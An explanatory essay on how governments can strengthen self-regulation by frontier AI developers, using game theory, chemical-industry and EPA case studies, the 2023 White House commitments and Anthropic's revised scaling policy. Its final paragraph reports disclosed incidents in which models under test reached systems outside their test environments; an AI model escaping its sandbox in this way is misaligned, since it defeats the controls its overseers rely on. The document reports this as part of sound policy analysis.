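# How government can strengthen industry self-regulation in frontier AI

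## What self-regulation is and what government can add to it

Self-regulation means that companies set, follow and police their own rules without being legally required to. A firm can write a code of conduct and hold its staff to it, or an industry can form a trade association that sets rules for its members. Hemphill and Longstreet (2023), in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, place both on a spectrum from unregulated markets to state ownership. They cite research from 1983 that identified a mixture as the most promising approach, with industry writing the rules and government overseeing them. Several governments have begun to try some version of this mixture with frontier AI companies.

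Those companies are usually called frontier developers. They train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives practical reasons for singling them out. There are few of them, so the state can follow what they do without a huge increase in staff. Other companies tend to copy their practices, and new and dangerous capabilities will probably appear in their models first. Ball would aim rules at the firm rather than the model, because developers adjust their models almost weekly and a threshold that fits today's best systems will soon cover ordinary ones from much smaller companies.

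### Safety frameworks

Since 2023 many frontier developers have written down their rules in safety frameworks, which are plans for identifying, testing and limiting severe risks from their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main terms of twelve frameworks. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Many use "if-then commitments", in which the developer names a capability in advance and says what it will do if a model turns out to have it.

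For example, if a test shows that a model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer tightens its security, restricts access to the model and monitors its use in real time. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that their new models could give such help, and they released them with extra safeguards as a precaution.

Under a rule of this kind, someone still has to choose the test, decide how much help counts as meaningful, and deal with a company that skips the test because a rival is about to launch. The frameworks also differ on what should follow a bad result. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta does not release a model in its "high" risk tier, while OpenAI's "High" tier calls for safeguards and security controls, and only its "Critical" tier halts further development. Aviation and nuclear power set numerical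 levels of acceptable risk, but the frameworks rarely do, and there is no standard outside audit to check whether a company follows its own framework.

### Who writes the rule, who checks it and who punishes a breach

The company, its competitors or the state can do each of those three jobs, and the forms of regulation differ mainly in who does which. The biological-weapons test can serve as the example for each form.

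Under plain self-regulation, the developer picks the test, runs it, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model. It faces no legal penalty if it breaks its commitments. *Beyond Training* (2026), a classification of ways to govern AI systems in use, describes enforcement in such arrangements as relying on reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure. Under coordinated self-regulation, competitors also adopt a common test and can see whether the others run it. Rivals can then hold a developer that cheats to account, although they cannot fine it.

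Government can add management-based regulation, which requires a company to plan for a risk without prescribing the measures or the result. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a company's work they apply to. A technology-based rule applies to the acting stage, for example by requiring a company to run a particular test with specified questions. A performance-based rule applies to the output, for example by prohibiting the release of any model that raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon above a certain level. A management-based rule applies to planning, for example by requiring a company to work out how its models might help someone make such a weapon, write down what it will do about it, and keep records that show it did so.

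Whoever designs the law can choose whether an agency must approve the plan. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to have hazard plans. Processors do not need advance approval, but inspectors may read the plan and the records, and a company whose plan falls short of the requirements is in violation.

Enforced self-regulation is an older and stricter idea, which the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) to control corporate crime. In his model, government compels each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and citizens' groups may comment before it decides. The company then sets up an independent group of internal inspectors, and the state's inspectors spend most of their time checking that this group is independent and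 tough. If management overrules the group, the compliance director must tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the company's own rules is against the law. Under this model, an AI developer would propose its own biological-weapons test and an agency would approve it. Skipping the test would then be an offence, even though no statute mentions it.

Coglianese and Lazer note that their model, management-based regulation, resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, and real laws often borrow from both. A management-based law can require only that a company have a plan that meets general criteria, whereas enforced self-regulation turns the company's own promises into binding rules. Meta-regulation is a looser term that covers both. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, uses it for deliberate efforts to get private firms to create their own internal regulations,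 and mentions the nickname "regulation of self-regulation".

Direct regulation is at the far end, where officials write the test, check that the company has passed it and punish failure. *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* (Coglianese and Nash, 2015) describes the reasoning behind this approach, which treats a company as a rational actor and threatens penalties to deter bad conduct. The strongest form of direct regulation for AI is prior approval, under which a developer may not release a model, or may not train it, until government consents. This differs from the approval step in Braithwaite's scheme, in which the agency approves the rulebook and the company then decides, within those rules, what to release.

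| Form | Who writes the biological-weapons test | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer | The developer | Nobody with legal power; customers, staff and the press may react |
| Coordinated self-regulation | Developers jointly | The developers, who can see each other's conduct | The other developers, through pressure or exclusion |
| Management-based regulation | The developer, in a plan that the law requires | The developer, often with state inspectors or outside auditors | The state, if the plan is missing or inadequate or the company neglects duties the law attaches to it |
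| Enforced self-regulation | The developer, subject in Braithwaite's version to an agency's approval | Internal inspectors, whom the state audits | The state, for any breach of the developer's own rule |
| Direct regulation | The state | The state | The state |

### From pledges to statutes, and back to a pledge

Frontier AI has moved along this scale quickly, though not in one direction.

- July 2023: leading developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
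- May 2024: 16 developers promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- Later in 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force, and 17 Chinese companies publish safety pledges of their own.
- 2025: the EU issues a Code of Practice that helps developers comply with the Act, and California passes SB 53, a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.
- September 2026: six companies sign a one-page White House accord that, as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports, President Trump called "morally binding".

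The early pledges are at the self-regulation end of the table. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which scores several AI governance regimes against standards from political theory, fails the voluntary commitments on accountability because the companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. The European and Californian laws add legal duties. Bengio and colleagues judge that it is too early to say in detail how those duties have affected companies' practices, let alone the risks.

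### The argument for a mixture

The case for having government strengthen self-regulation, instead of replacing it or leaving it alone, comes down to four steps:

1. Developers know more than any regulator about the risks of their models and the ways to reduce them.
2. Competition keeps each developer from acting fully on that knowledge alone, because safety work costs time and money that a rival may choose not to spend.
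3. Public rules can remove this obstacle, by holding all the rivals to a duty of care and making their conduct visible, without dictating the measures.
4. So companies and government together can achieve better results than either would alone.

Braithwaite's evidence for something like the first premise came from interviews with more than 200 senior executives. At one Australian drug plant, the American parent company's inspectors, usually three of them, arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. A quality manager elsewhere slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them, which a government inspector had no legal power to do. These are anecdotes, partly from the more reputable firms in one industry, but they show what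 an insider can find out.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the corresponding case for AI. They argue that regulators know less than developers, and that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. The point about variety is somewhat weaker for frontier AI, because they have in mind everything from cancer screening to self-driving cars, whereas frontier developers are few and build broadly similar things. But the point about speed still applies, as does their argument that a uniform performance test suits a car's braking system much better than a model that people can use for almost anything.

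Even if developers know more than the regulator, as the first premise holds, they may not know enough. One of Ball's reasons for governing frontier AI is that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. A drug company's inspectors knew what a full-strength sample looked like, but a developer that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons may be unsure whether a good result means the model is safe or the test is weak.

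On the second premise, Braithwaite's diagnosis was broader. He wrote that companies may be more capable than government of regulating themselves but are "not necessarily more willing". He expected voluntary programmes to stop violations that cost a company money or cost it nothing, and some that are profitable only in the short term, but he expected companies to ignore most recommendations that went further. Even a company with no competitors could behave this way. Competition adds a separate problem, because a company willing to pay for a longer test may fear falling behind one that isn't. The two problems need different remedies. Letting rivals agree on a common test helps a willing company that fears being undercut, but it does very little about an unwilling one, which needs to face a penalty.

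The third premise implicitly assumes that an agency can recognise a bad plan with less knowledge than it takes to write a good one. Braithwaite's agency has to do this every time it sends a company's rules back. Some flaws are easy to see, such as a framework that contains no test for biological weapons. It is much harder to judge whether the test was demanding enough, or whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user. If the agency must take the developer's word on those points, the law adds little to self-regulation except paperwork.

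### Two objections from opposite sides

Some people think voluntary action suffices, or would if the industry took it seriously. An opinion piece in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, accepts that AI needs regulation but holds that nobody in government can or should try to design it. It relies on the law professor Aram Gavoor, who argues that the text of regulations ages faster than the technology and that effective self-regulation reduces the threat of rules from outside. Yet the piece concedes much of the second and third premises when it calls collaboration the biggest hurdle, because the AI industry is "wired for competition", and imagines an industry-designed body with enforcement powers from Congress.

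Others think government must both set the standard and apply it. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five proposals. The one that goes furthest in this direction is "Zero Trust AI Governance", which the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups published in 2023. It would have Congress prohibit some practices outright, make developers demonstrate compliance before and after release, and give outside auditors full access to their systems and data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter first step, in which companies would notify government of planned frontier training runs. Regulators might later require a risk assessment before each run. For anyone who doubts companies' willingness to regulate themselves, the problem with the mixed approach is that it lets the developer choose the biological-weapons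 test, which may be the most important choice.

### The levers

Government has seven main ways to add what self-regulation lacks.

1. It can threaten regulation, so that companies have a reason to act before any law exists.
2. It can pass laws that require every frontier developer to write a risk plan and follow it.
3. It can require public disclosure and incident reports, so that outsiders can compare a developer's promises with events.
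4. It can arrange or require evaluations and independent audits, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's own account of a test.
5. It can permit competitors to cooperate on safety. Ball warns that companies which share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law.
6. It can supervise self-regulatory organisations, industry bodies that make and enforce rules for their members.
7. It can punish breaches, and in the last resort it can decide for itself which models developers may release.

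## Why companies that want safety rules fail to keep them alone

Suppose two frontier developers are about to release models, and each must decide whether to spend some months testing whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Each would rather both test than neither. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations of how both could still skip the test, and government would need to respond differently to each.

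### A game in which skipping always pays

Each number in the table sums up how well a developer does, counting profit, reputation and any harm it cares about. The first number in each cell is developer A's and the second is developer B's.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A skips | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If company B tests, company A gets 8 by testing and 10 by skipping, because skipping lets it launch months earlier. If B skips, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. A does better by skipping in both cases, which makes skipping its dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

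Both companies would happily sign a pledge to test, since each gains if the other keeps it, but both would then break it. Trust doesn't help either, because even if A is certain that B will test, A gets 10 by skipping the tests and 8 by testing.

A penalty does help. Skipping testing gains a developer exactly 2 in either column, so testing becomes dominant once the expected penalty for skipping is above 2. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that somebody detects the breach and imposes it. A fine worth 10 with a one-in-four chance of being imposed has an expected penalty of 2.5, which is enough, but with a one-in-ten chance the expected penalty is 1, and both developers still skip.

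### A game in which each developer waits for the other

The payoff for skipping tests while the rival runs them could fall from 10 to 7 if large customers avoided the only untested model on the market, or if the company's best researchers resigned.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 8, 8 | 3, 7 |
| A skips | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If its rival tests, A now does better by testing too, with a payoff of 8 instead of 7, but if its rival skips testing, A still does better by skipping. The game therefore has two equilibria, both developers testing and both skipping, because in either case neither developer gains by changing course alone. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt.

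Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let q be the probability A assigns to B testing. Testing gives A an average payoff of 8q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 5q, and skipping gives it 7q + 5(1 − q), or 5 + 2q. Testing is better when 3q is greater than 2, so A tests if it thinks the probability that B will test is above two thirds. If A puts that probability at one half, it will skip, even though it would test if it trusted B to do the same.

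So the first game needs sanctions, while the second needs only information that a rival can believe, such as published test results. Weak sanctions also have more effect in the second game. An expected penalty of 1 changes nothing in the first game but lowers the threshold in the second from two thirds to one third.

### Which game frontier AI resembles

Nobody can observe these payoffs directly, and what companies say about them is poor evidence. In both games, a developer gains if its rival tests, so it has a reason to announce that it will test if others do.

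Companies' conduct is better evidence, and it suggests that the answer depends on how much the safety measure costs. In explaining a revision of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, alone and at reasonable cost. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Some other companies have since built similar ones. For measures at that cost, developers seem to be in the second game, or in no dilemma at all. The first game better fits a measure that would delay a launch by months, or security strong enough to keep out the most capable state hackers.

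Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the problem is more general. He says a developer that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model's computing. He cites OpenAI's cuts to pre-release testing time as one result.

Real competition also has more than two players. Suppose a single untested launch is enough to spoil the reward for testing. In the second game, a developer then has reason to test only if it believes the probability that all its rivals will test is above two thirds. If it has five rivals and treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be about 92% confident in each. Having only a few frontier developers therefore helps, but distrust of just one can be enough to lead the others to skip testing.

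A national penalty doesn't reach foreign developers, so a common complaint is that safety laws give the lead to other countries. This is true in the first game, where a domestic developer facing an expected penalty above 2 will test and its foreign competitor will skip testing. The domestic company then gets 3, down from the 5 it would get with no law, and the foreign one gets 10. The complaint is wrong in the second game. There, the foreign developer knows that its rival will test, so its own best reply is to test too, and both get 8.

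Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reduce the benefit of testing. A company can't recall such a model once it is public, and users can remove its safeguards. If a capable one is already available, two companies that carefully test their own models prevent less harm. Suppose this lowers the payoff when both test in the second game from 8 to 6. Skipping tests while the rival tests still yields 7, so the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

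### Shared reputation and free riding

Developers would be closer to the second game if customers and the public reliably punished whichever company skipped its tests. But outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe this problem in the American chemical industry. In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the whole industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from the rest.

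A shared reputation gives an industry a reason to write common rules, but it also gives each company a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a safety improvement costs one firm 4 and is worth 10 to the industry's reputation. With ten equal firms, the one that pays gets back only 1, and the other nine free ride, benefiting without paying. A firm with half the industry's business would get back 5 and might go ahead anyway. King and Lenox take this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that large groups need sanctions but that a small group may contain a member with enough at stake to pay even if the others don't.

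Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that companies can free-ride on an association's lobbying without joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes two problems among companies that do join: adverse selection, where poor performers join for the good reputation that membership gives them, and moral hazard, where members do less than they promised because nobody is checking.

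King and Lenox explain a further difficulty by comparing the chemical industry with fishing. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they depend on. Chemical companies were protecting their public reputation, which a trade association can improve through public relations while the pollution continues.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, since renamed the American Chemistry Council, made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and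 Lenox's study the association had expelled no company for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic emissions that American plants must report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business.

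Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong, as Olson's theory would predict, and so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme shifted public attention to the companies outside it.

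Members also improved more slowly than similar firms. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That stricter method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about the claim that Responsible Care made its members worse, and are more confident that it did not make them better. Their models also explain very little of the variation between firms, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

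Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reach a harsher conclusion. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to separate the programme's effect from differences in the kinds of company that join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. This is a large effect, given that pollution across all the plants in their sample was falling by about 4% a year.

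The same researchers found the reverse for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that Responsible Care cut serious accidents at members' plants by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. This result is much less secure, because in the raw figures members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The reduction appears only when members' accidents are compared with a modelled estimate of 4.31 for the same plants without the programme, and it is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

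Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why a voluntary programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents lowers a company's own insurance and liability costs, and much of it takes only management attention. Cutting emissions can require new equipment and often earns the company nothing. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran recommend treating voluntary programmes as a complement to regulation.

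In 2005 the association began requiring certification by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found no discernible effect on accidents, a result they repeated in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. The auditors certified management practices, so a plant could presumably pass without reducing its emissions.

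On pollution, the chemical industry seems to fit the first game. Its emissions figures were public throughout, although adjusting them for size and toxicity took some work, and members still did no better than non-members. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". They contrast chemicals with nuclear power, where operators inspected one another with the backing of a federal regulator.

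### The 2023 White House commitments

King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' promises because the law already required plants to report what they emitted. AI developers had no similar reporting duty when they made their voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

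The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its model to look for weaknesses. Sixteen companies had signed, the last of them Apple in 2024, so there were 480 answers to score. Two researchers scored each answer separately, using documents the companies had released by the end of 2024, and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

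The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each got 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. This looks better for voluntary associations than the evidence from the chemical industry does, but it can't show that belonging to the forum changed anything, because its members also have the most advanced models and get the most public attention.

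Scores varied widely between commitments. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps promote them. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model's parameters. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, and the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate either, and most of those companies passed automatically.

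A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so, which can be sensible for security measures. In other places the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Nobody recorded what the companies were doing before July 2023, so a high score may reflect practices they already had.

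In the second game, though, missing evidence is itself a problem, because a developer tests only if it is fairly sure that its rivals will. At the end of 2024, anyone relying on the public record could have confirmed only about half of what the signatories had promised.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if those safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without this promise.

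The company gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not settle how dangerous a model was. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't prove that the risk is high either, and by the time a long laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available. Second, Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth and had made little progress on safety. Third, the safeguards the company expected to need for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

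Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

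The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own it will keep its existing safeguards, publish safety goals that it does not treat as binding, and issue a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its stronger promises depend on its competitors:

- If it has, or is about to have, a model that could do the work of its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
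- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

The second promise is the strategy of a player in the assurance game, with a high threshold because it requires evidence about every competitor. But the most likely situation may be one the list leaves out, in which several developers are close together and none can be sure about the others. In that case, Anthropic reserves the right to pause but does not promise to.

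Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier promise to pause was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pause had therefore always depended on what rivals did, but many people read it as binding and the company did not correct them.

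Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They accept that the collective action problem is real, and they think it better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise that Anthropic would not carry out. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger a very expensive response. They worry most that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps legislators in a way that a candid risk report will not. They also expect some rivals to weaken their own commitments without adopting the risk reports, in which Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They argue that if competition is really the obstacle, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

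In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely instead on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. His complaint would hold even if Anthropic had no competitors, because a company that can rewrite its own rules under pressure isn't bound by them.

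Nine months after the revision, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A company in the first game would not be willing, so either the pause must hurt Anthropic less than that game assumes or Anthropic must care more about the risk. The pause is also narrower than the original promise, which covered training as well as release. The second game will look like the better description of the industry if Anthropic's competitors now hold back too, and the first will if they use the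 time to get ahead.

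## How the threat of regulation induces voluntary action

A developer in the prisoner's dilemma runs its safety tests only if skipping them would leave it worse off. A regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose stricter rules if companies don't act themselves, can have this effect before any law exists. Officials don't need inspectors or much knowledge of how to test a model, but companies have to believe that not acting would be worse for them. Economists worked out this logic in the late 1990s, when they were trying to explain why polluters were cutting emissions that no law required them to cut.

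### When acting costs less than waiting

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli describe a company and a regulator who bargain over a voluntary programme, knowing that the legislature may pass a law if they fail to agree. The company accepts the programme if it costs less than the expected cost of the law, which is the cost of complying multiplied by the probability that the law passes.

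Suppose a voluntary programme would cost a company 40 and a law would cost it 100. The law is more expensive partly because it may demand more, and partly because the company can't choose the cheapest way to comply. If the probability of a law is 0.5, waiting costs 50 on average, so the company acts and saves 10. If the probability is 0.3, waiting costs 30 on average and the company does nothing. The break-even probability is 0.4, so the threat can work even when a law is less likely than not.

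This assumes that acting removes the threat completely. If acting only cuts the probability of a law from 0.5 to 0.2, the company pays 40 to avoid an expected cost of 30, so it is better off waiting. The company may also prefer to lobby. If spending 5 on lobbying would cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, lobbying and waiting would cost 35 on average, which is less than the programme's 40.

### Doing just enough

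A company that refuses a programme costing 40 may still agree to a smaller one, whose size depends on what officials will accept. Suppose the law would bring public benefits of 200, while a voluntary programme, being more flexible, brings benefits of 4 for every 1 the company spends. For simplicity, suppose also that officials care only about these benefits, although Segerson and Miceli's regulator also counts the costs. If the probability of a law is 0.5, officials can expect benefits of 100 from waiting, so they will accept any programme that brings at least that much.

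| Probability of a law | Smallest programme officials would accept | Largest programme the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Costs 25, brings benefits of 100 | Costs 50, brings benefits of 200 |
| 0.3 | Costs 15, brings benefits of 60 | Costs 30, brings benefits of 120 |

If the probability of legislation is 0.5 and the regulator bargains well, the public gets as much as the law would have given it, at half the cost to the company. If the regulator bargains badly, the public gets half as much. Segerson and Miceli conclude that voluntary agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending on the strength of the threat and who has the bargaining power. A company facing a weak threat may therefore make a weak promise instead of refusing, so its signature is poor evidence that government pushed it hard.

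Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, reach a similar result without any bargaining. In their model, a law comes only if citizens organise to demand it, and organising is expensive. If a law would be worth 100 to citizens and a successful campaign would cost them 30, they would gain 70 by campaigning. A company that voluntarily gives them 70 therefore removes their reason to campaign, and it has no reason to give them the full 100.

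Both sides can still gain from voluntary action, because neither has to pay for a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which both gain, and found some support for their theory in data on toxic releases in American states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and companies reduced their releases more where membership had grown.

Citizens in this model can see how much a company has done voluntarily. Outsiders could look up a chemical plant's emissions, but they would struggle to tell whether an AI developer's safeguards are worth 70 or 20. A developer might therefore head off the campaign with safeguards that only appear to be worth 70.

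The threat of regulation also fades. A law stays in force until legislators repeal it, but the probability of a new one might fall from 0.5 in the month after an accident to 0.1 a year later. Because many safeguards cost money every year, a company that adopted them only to avoid a law has reason to cut back quietly once legislators lose interest. Outsiders may not notice if they can't see the safeguards.

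### When the threat hangs over a whole industry

Legislators usually threaten a whole industry rather than a single company, which allows the same free riding that weakened Responsible Care. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2008) analyses a government that sets a pollution target for an industry and will tax every firm's emissions if the industry misses it.

In a version with the earlier numbers, six companies must together do work costing 240, or 40 each. If they don't finish it, there is a 0.5 probability of a law that would cost each of them 100. If one company refuses to take part, the other five can cover its share by paying 48 each, which is still less than the 50 each would expect to lose if the agreement failed. If a second company refuses, the remaining four would have to pay 60 each, so they let the agreement fail. The stable outcome is therefore five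 companies paying and one contributing nothing. None of the five will leave, because the agreement would then fail and the company that left would expect to lose 50 instead of paying 48.

Dawson and Segerson show that such agreements can meet their target even when some firms free-ride. The total cost is higher than under a tax, because fewer firms make the cuts and each further cut costs a firm more than the last.

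The result applies only partly to frontier AI. A tonne of pollution cut at one plant makes up for a tonne released at another, but extra testing by five developers does not make a sixth developer's model safe. An AI agreement with one free rider might satisfy legislators and last for years without addressing the most dangerous model on the market.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists say that companies negotiate in the "shadow of hierarchy" when the state could impose a decision if the talks fail. The phrase is associated with the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examined voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries and found that the prospect of European legislation gave companies an important reason to regulate themselves.

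The economists' models take the probability of a law as given. Work on the shadow of hierarchy focuses more on whether the state could carry out its threat. A divided legislature may be unable to pass a law, and an agency without expertise may be unable to write one that works. This complicates the argument that government should rely on developers because they know more. Officials who understand less about a technology have a greater need for companies to regulate themselves, but their threat to regulate is also less credible.

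### The 33/50 programme

The best-studied test of voluntary action by polluters is the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. The EPA asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The national goals were to cut releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. About 1,300 companies joined. Each chose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it.

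Releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But the EPA counted reductions from 1988, three years before the programme began, and included those at companies that never joined. Several groups of economists therefore tried to estimate what the participants would have done without the programme, and reached different conclusions.

In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that joining the program led chemical companies to significantly reduce their toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. They also found that the chance to avoid liability and the high costs of mandatory rules gave companies a strong incentive to join, which supports the threat model.

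Later studies were less favourable. In *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (2006), Gamper-Rabindran excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies already had to phase out by law and weighted the rest by their danger to health. In several major industries, including chemicals, she found no reduction she could credit to the programme. Vidovic and Khanna (a different Khanna) concluded in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007) that the decline at participating plants continued a trend that had begun before the programme.

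Innes and Sam (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. They estimated that participants did reduce pollution and that regulators rewarded them with less scrutiny. If that is right, the incentive came from inspectors enforcing existing laws, not from the prospect of a new one.

The mixed record is less damaging to the theory than it may seem, because 33/50 carried only a weak threat. Congress had already told the EPA in 1990 to regulate hazardous air pollutants, and the EPA would do so whether or not a particular company joined. Joining did little to change the probability of regulation, so under the model companies had little reason to pay to take part. But the results count against the belief that it is enough to ask companies to improve and praise those that agree.

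### The White House accord of September 2026

The American government's main agreement with frontier developers came after a series of safety failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems outside their test environments. Some industry leaders were asking for slower development.

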